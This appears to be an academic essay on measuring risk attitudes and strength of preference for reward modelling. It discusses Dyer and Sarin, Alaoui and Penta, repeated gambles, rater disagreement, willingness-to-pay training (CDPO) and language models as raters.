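Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, explain the difference with oranges. Suppose someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin toss for eight oranges or none. The coin toss gives four oranges on average, so economists would normally call this person risk averse. But perhaps the first three oranges are worth as much to them as the next five. Three oranges are then worth half as much as eight, and the risk itself has no effect on their choice.

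Dyer and Sarin therefore use two scales. The vNM utility u ranks lotteries, and v measures strength of preference, so v(w) − v(x) is larger than v(y) − v(z) when w improves on x by more than y improves on z. If the plot of u against v is a straight line, the person is neutral to risk relative to their strength of preference. If the plot flattens towards the top, they dislike the risk itself.

For the medical answers, a researcher could ask raters to compare the improvements without mentioning a gamble. If they say that going from the harmful answer C to B is four times as large an improvement as going from B to A, then v(B) is 0.8. The difference between 0.8 and 0.95 comes from how the raters respond to risk.

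Economists have long disagreed about whether the two scales, utility over lotteries (u) and strength of preference, should match. In 1954 Daniel Ellsberg distinguished von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility from the older kind, which economists such as Alfred Marshall had used for choices without risk. According to Schmidt and Zank's *Chance Theory* (2013), Leonard Savage, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa also warned in the 1950s that u need not measure strength of preference. John Harsanyi argued instead that preferences between lotteries should depend only on how strongly people feel about the outcomes.

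The vNM axioms don't guarantee that the scales match. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* shows that they match only if the way a person compares improvements in one possible state of the world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. If it does, the coin-toss questions about differences described earlier still measure differences in u, but not strength of preference.

Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, show how both attitudes can fit inside a single vNM utility. They imagine a second good that serves as a yardstick. Its value simply adds to the value f of the outcome, and having more of it never changes a person's choices between gambles. They prove that u must then be g(f), where g is either a straight line or an exponential curve with one parameter, α. The function f describes how much the person values each outcome, and α describes their attitude to "pure risk".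 With v in place of f, and both scales running from 0 to 1, this gives

$$u=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha v}}{1-e^{-\alpha}}$$

A rater with v(B) = 0.8 and u(B) = 0.95 has an α of about 2.75. An answer halfway up the strength scale would then have a utility of 0.80. If the formula holds, a researcher could ask riskless questions about most outputs and use only a few gambles to estimate α.

### Experiments that measured both scales

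Smidts (1997), in *The relationship between risk attitude and strength of preference*, measured both scales in two consecutive years for 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices. The data clearly ruled out a straight line between u and v and favoured an exponential curve, the shape that Alaoui and Penta later derived. But most farmers were risk seeking relative to their strength of preference, the opposite of the cautious rater above. Farmers' measured attitudes in the first year also correlated only weakly with those in the second. If raters' attitudes to risk are this hard to measure or this changeable, a model trained on one week's answers could differ noticeably from one trained on another's.

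Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, found no such gap between the scales after correcting for distorted probabilities. They first used the trade-off method, which is unaffected by such distortions, to find amounts of money that were equally spaced in utility for 47 economics students. They then asked the students, without mentioning risk, which amounts were equal improvements. The two series did not differ significantly at any step.

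They also asked 34 of the students to name sums of money they considered as good as a gamble. The resulting utilities agreed with those from the first two methods when the better prize had a one in three chance, but not when it had a two in three chance. The discrepancy disappeared when they assumed that people treat a two in three chance as if it were about 51%, the average found in earlier studies.

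On this account, u and v are the same scale, and the apparent dislike of risk comes from misjudged probabilities. The evidence is moderate. The p-values for the comparison of the two series ranged from 0.12 to 0.21, so the sample of 47 may have been too small to detect a real difference. The sums were also hypothetical. When the students answered lottery-equivalent questions, in which they named a probability, the correction made the disagreement worse. Standard gambles in which raters name a break-even probability may have the same problem.

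Misjudged probabilities could explain the whole gap in the medical example, since the earlier calculation from Tversky and Kahneman's estimates showed that they can make a u(B) of 0.8 look like 0.95. To test this, a researcher could ask raters which answer is as good as a one in three chance of A and a two in three chance of C, because people on average treat a one in three chance correctly. A rater who truly dislikes risk, with an α of 2.75, would choose an answer 14 percent of the way up the strength scale, while a rater who only distorts probabilities would choose one 33 percent of the way up.

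### Whether a model should copy raters' caution

Training on expected reward requires u, whatever produced its curvature. If developers used v(B) = 0.8 instead, the model would prefer the gamble G, which has a 90 percent chance of A, to the safe policy S, even though the rater would refuse G. Dyer and Sarin agree that someone who only wants to rank lotteries does not need to separate the two influences. This argument is sound if developers want to follow the rater's preferences and the measurement is undistorted.

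But there are reasons not to follow the rater's preferences. The patient bears the risk, not the rater. Two raters who agree exactly on how good each answer is could still produce different models because one is more averse to risk. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also questions the wider assumption that AI systems should follow people's preferences at all. On such a view, a refused gamble may be evidence about what matters to someone without being an instruction to follow.

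Replacing u with v isn't neutral either. Dietrich (2025) describes utility as a mixture of welfare and people's attitude to risks to their welfare. He says Harsanyi's argument for maximising total utility questionably assumes that society is neutral to such risks, which overrules people who are not. He proposes that society adopt people's average attitude to risk instead. For a medical model, this would mean the average attitude of patients, since they bear the consequences, and an annotator's attitude is at best a substitute for it.

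Developers can check whether the source of the curvature affects their decision. With v(B) at 0.8 and u(B) at 0.95, the two scales rank the gamble and the safe policy differently only if the gamble's chance of A is between 80 and 95 percent. Below that range the safe policy scores higher on both scales, and above it the gamble does.

### One conversation or a million

A rater who answers a standard gamble usually imagines one patient, while a deployed model may answer the same question a million times. Many people think repetition makes a risk more acceptable. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his lunch companions a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept 100 such tosses.

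Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, called this a fallacy. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss no matter how much he had won or lost so far. After 99 tosses he would refuse the last one, so 100 tosses are no better for him than 99. The same reasoning reduces 99 to 98, and eventually to none. The colleague could still be consistent if he would accept a single toss at some levels of wealth. He also had a good reason to like the series, because the chance of losing money over 100 tosses is about one in 2,300.

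Redelmeier and Tversky report in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (1992) that physicians, too, decide differently when they consider cases one at a time than when they consider the broader picture. People in their study sometimes rejected a single gamble but accepted repeated plays of it. This needn't be a mistake, because one play and many plays are different prospects, as *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance* points out. People violate expected utility more clearly if they judge an identical series differently when they see its parts one at a time than when they see them together.

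Whether a million conversations should change the choice between S and G depends on how their outcomes combine.

If each patient's outcome counts separately and the values add up, repeating the choice doesn't change which option is better. With u(B) = 0.95, a million patients get a total of 950,000 from S and about 900,000 from G, the same ratio as for one patient. Having more patients makes G's total more predictable without raising its expected value per patient.

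With many patients, a developer who cares only about total welfare faces almost no uncertainty, so their own dislike of risk gives them no reason to avoid G. But each patient still faces a one in ten chance of harm. If patients mind that risk, the developer has a reason to use u. If only the developer minds it, they should use v, which gives G the higher total, 900,000 to 800,000.

Suppose an agent does 1,000 small jobs for a company. A quick method saves 60 minutes nine times out of ten and otherwise wastes 120 minutes, while a slow method always saves 36 minutes. A rater who imagines one job might choose the slow method. But the quick method saves 42 minutes on average, and if failures are independent, the chance that it saves less time than the slow method over all 1,000 jobs is below one in a thousand. The company cares about the total, so a utility curve measured on single jobs would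 make the agent too cautious.

Repetition can also make a small risk unacceptable. Suppose a single fatal answer would end public trust in a model. If the chance of a fatal answer is one in a million per conversation, the chance of at least one in a million conversations is 63 percent. A rater who judges one conversation at a time would probably regard the one-in-a-million risk as negligible. Adding up the utilities of individual conversations can't represent the developer's concern, because a second fatal answer would do no further damage to trust.

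**Shared errors.** The law of large numbers makes total losses predictable only if failures are largely independent. If a model has learned the wrong dose of a drug in training, nearly everyone who asks about that drug may get the same wrong answer. A 10 percent chance of such an error is closer to a single gamble affecting a million patients than to a million separate gambles, so a developer who dislikes large total losses has reason to be cautious.

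Telling raters that a policy will run many times may not be enough to make them think about the total. *Risk aversion or myopia?* (1999) reports that people judging repeated gambles reacted to the size of the loss on a single play, even when the distribution of total returns stayed the same. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* reviews earlier experiments and concludes that people choose the option with the higher average more often when they will play repeatedly. But it also reports that the common-ratio effect, a well-known violation of independence, persists under repeated play. If the totals are what matters, researchers should therefore describe them directly, for instance as the number of excellent and harmful answers in a million.

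### When raters disagree

So far we have assumed that all raters share one attitude to risk. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) covers the case where they differ. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the purpose of the rating. It proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their average win rate (the Borda count), as in the earlier example of voting on colours.

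In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the poorer students badly need to know about it. Suppose 80 percent of users gain 0.1 from leaving it out and 20 percent gain 1 from including it. Including it has the higher average value, 0.20 against 0.08, but leaving it out wins 80 percent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They show that least-squares regression on people's utilities would recover the average instead.

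Lottery questions could provide utilities for such a regression, but they don't give different people a common unit. If each student's scale ran from 0 for the worse answer to 1 for the better one, the averages would be 0.8 for leaving the grant out and 0.2 for including it, the same as the vote shares. Developers could add a third answer as a shared reference point, such as one that makes a student miss the application deadline. The lottery questions would then show how much the grant information matters to each student relative to missing the deadline. To average the results, developers would still have to assume that missing the deadline is equally bad for everyone.

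Lotteries can also reveal disagreements that choices between single outputs hide. Suppose everyone ranks A over B over C, but 60 percent of raters have u(B) = 0.86 and the other, more cautious 40 percent have u(B) = 0.98. A majority prefers G to S, but the average u(B) is 0.908, which favours S. If developers gave each cautious rater's utilities half as much weight, the average would be 0.89, which favours G. More data can't settle the choice between G and S, because it depends on how developers decide to weigh people against each other.

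The rule they choose also affects whether raters answer honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters under ordinary preference learning can gain by misreporting their preferences. Averaging u(B) gives them an incentive to exaggerate. If the bolder 60 percent all claimed that B was worth 0, the average would drop to 0.39, while the cautious group could raise it only to 0.916 by claiming 1. The median reduces this problem because a rater already below it can't lower it further by exaggerating.

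Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single number. They tested this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. The spread of the scores showed where the two goals conflicted, and penalising responses with a wide spread made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into unsafe behaviour). This safeguard is useful, but it addresses disagreement about one fixed answer and doesn't measure how much risk of a harmful answer anyone would accept.

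### Asking what an improvement is worth

Willingness to pay is the main alternative to lottery questions, and researchers have used it to collect much more data from people judging language-model outputs. For the 25,000 judgements described earlier, Whitfill and Slocum told labellers that a payment meant the most they would spend to get the better response rather than the worse one. Some labellers instead gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and valued the others relative to it.

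Two payments chosen at random from the dataset, one high and one low, look sensible. The high one was 6.34, for getting a full answer to a question about data structures instead of just a spreadsheet error. The low one was 0.13, for getting the better of two accurate descriptions of the nuclear family. However, labellers agreed only about 67 percent of the time on a small set of shared examples, and each training example had a payment from just one person.

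Whitfill and Slocum train on the payments with a variant of DPO called CDPO (cardinal direct preference optimization). For a payment w to replace response y with y′, it minimises

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-w\Big)^2$$

Ordinary DPO records only which response won. CDPO also pushes the gap between the two scores toward the payment, so a large improvement influences training more than a small one.

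#### The choice between two models

In the most direct test, mentioned earlier, labellers compared whole models that differed on only three prompts. They first gave a preference and a payment for each prompt, and later chose between the models. The researchers let each method find its best mixture of the two models and checked whether that mixture gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred.

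CDPO succeeded in 90 percent of cases and DPO in 83 percent, a difference with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The reported success rates imply that labellers were indifferent between the models in 12 of the 48 cases where the methods disagreed. In the other 36, CDPO picked the preferred model 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is good evidence that payments help with trade-offs between prompts. A person's payments for three improvements predicted their overall choice much better than a count of wins did. But the test involved no gambles within a prompt, so it doesn't show where B belongs between A and C when risk is involved. Adding up three payments is also much easier than judging a model over thousands of prompts.

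#### Training results

In a simulated experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used a reward model's scores as the true utilities. CDPO received the exact difference in score for each pair, while DPO received only the sign. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with CDPO had a 50 percent higher average reward, and CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This shows that CDPO can use information about the size of differences, but it doesn't show that people's payments contain the right information, because the simulated labels had no errors.

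They then trained on the human payments:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks held-out responses as the labeller did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

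CDPO did better on the improvements that labellers valued most and worse on style, as intended. These results are less convincing than those of the two-model test because several figures are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, the paper gives no error bars, and the figures depend heavily on the penalty weight β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO's payment-weighted score was 75.6 percent against 47.2 percent for DPO. With β at 0.25, both methods scored below 30 percent. CDPO had the higher payment-weighted score in all three settings, so the evidence that it beats DPO on this measure is stronger than the evidence for how much.

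Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry formula, because the payments cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would. This is weak evidence, since the formula describes errors in repeated judgements of one pair, not how the size of improvements varies across different pairs.

#### What payments assume

Dyer and Sarin explained earlier why a method like Whitfill and Slocum's has to assume that each extra dollar has the same value. Money introduces a second attribute, and payments measure strength of preference only if the value of an improvement doesn't depend on how much money the person has left. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical payments make no major difference. To compare labellers, they divide each person's payments by that person's standard deviation, which gives everyone's payments the same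 spread even if some people really do think the stakes vary more.

The most important assumption here is about risk. Whitfill and Slocum's proof that payments identify the best model treats payments as differences in vNM utility, which is correct only if Alaoui and Penta's α is zero. Money can serve as the yardstick in their terms, so payments reveal f but not α. Suppose a rater would pay $10 to replace C with A and $8 to replace C with B. These payments put B at 0.8, and training on them would favour G. But the same rater may have a break-even probability of 0.95 and refuse G.

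A researcher could therefore use payments to compare improvements cheaply across many prompts, and a few dozen gambles to test whether the same scale predicts choices under risk. If it doesn't, the researcher can estimate α from the gambles, provided that they also fit the exponential curve and probability distortion doesn't explain the difference.

Other kinds of feedback have similar limits. A rating scale might let people say that one response is "slightly better" or "much better" than another. Whitfill and Slocum note that such scales rank responses but don't measure how much better one is than another, since a rating of 5 doesn't mean five times as good as a rating of 1. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that current approaches lack a mathematical framework for training reward models on graded feedback, and they propose one in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Response times need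 no extra question, but they also reflect reading speed and how obvious a difference is. Even if perfected, both methods would measure strength of preference rather than acceptable risk. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of richer feedback, describes the relationships between types of feedback, training methods and evaluation as often unclear.

### Language models as raters

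Language models can read sets of long answers much faster than people and could answer thousands of lottery questions cheaply. Their answers would yield a utility scale only if they were reasonably consistent with the vNM axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) summarises several tests of this. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models mostly satisfied the expected-utility axioms, including independence, although some of the goals implied by their choices were unappealing. Tak and colleagues found widespread violations in 2026, but models that reasoned more before answering violated the axioms much less. The models they tested also avoided options with unknown probabilities, which suggests that lottery questions for models should state the odds.

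An earlier study tested whether GPT-3.5 divided budgets consistently in four areas, including risk. Its average score was above 0.997 on an index where 1 means some utility function explains every choice, higher than people scored in similar experiments. The problems were easy to answer consistently because they involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets. In another study, giving a model a specialist role such as "economist" made its choices substantially less consistent.

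Andrews proposes training models to be more consistent. For choices under uncertainty, a program would present a model with made-up investment problems and penalise answers that no combination of beliefs and utilities could explain. This requires no human labels because the program only checks whether the answers fit together. But as Andrews emphasises, consistency doesn't determine a model's goals. A model that always answered as if u(B) were 0.5 could satisfy every axiom while accepting a 50 percent risk of the harmful answer.

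Even consistent answers may not express any one person's preferences. Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because there is no reason to expect answers to be consistent between roles. A model asked to answer as a cautious doctor and then as a hurried patient could reasonably give two different values of u(B). The researcher who writes the role therefore partly decides whose attitude to risk the answers represent. Without a role, the answers may reflect the model's earlier training on choices between single outputs. Using them to correct a Bradley–Terry scale could then reintroduce the spacing that the lottery questions were meant to check.

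The best test would compare a model's answers with those of the people it stands in for. A researcher could collect lottery choices from patients on 50 prompts, ask the model to predict them, and use the model on further prompts only if its predictions were accurate. If its estimates of u(B) were 0.03 too low on average, the researcher could add 0.03 to its estimates for other prompts. But estimates that are right on average could still be wrong for particular groups of patients or for rare harms. A model that predicted people's choices perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes about probability.

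Language models could more safely help with the factual parts of the task, such as pointing out a wrong dose, describing its likely consequences, or counting how often a policy produces each kind of answer. Experts can check this work, and patients can then decide how much risk they would accept.
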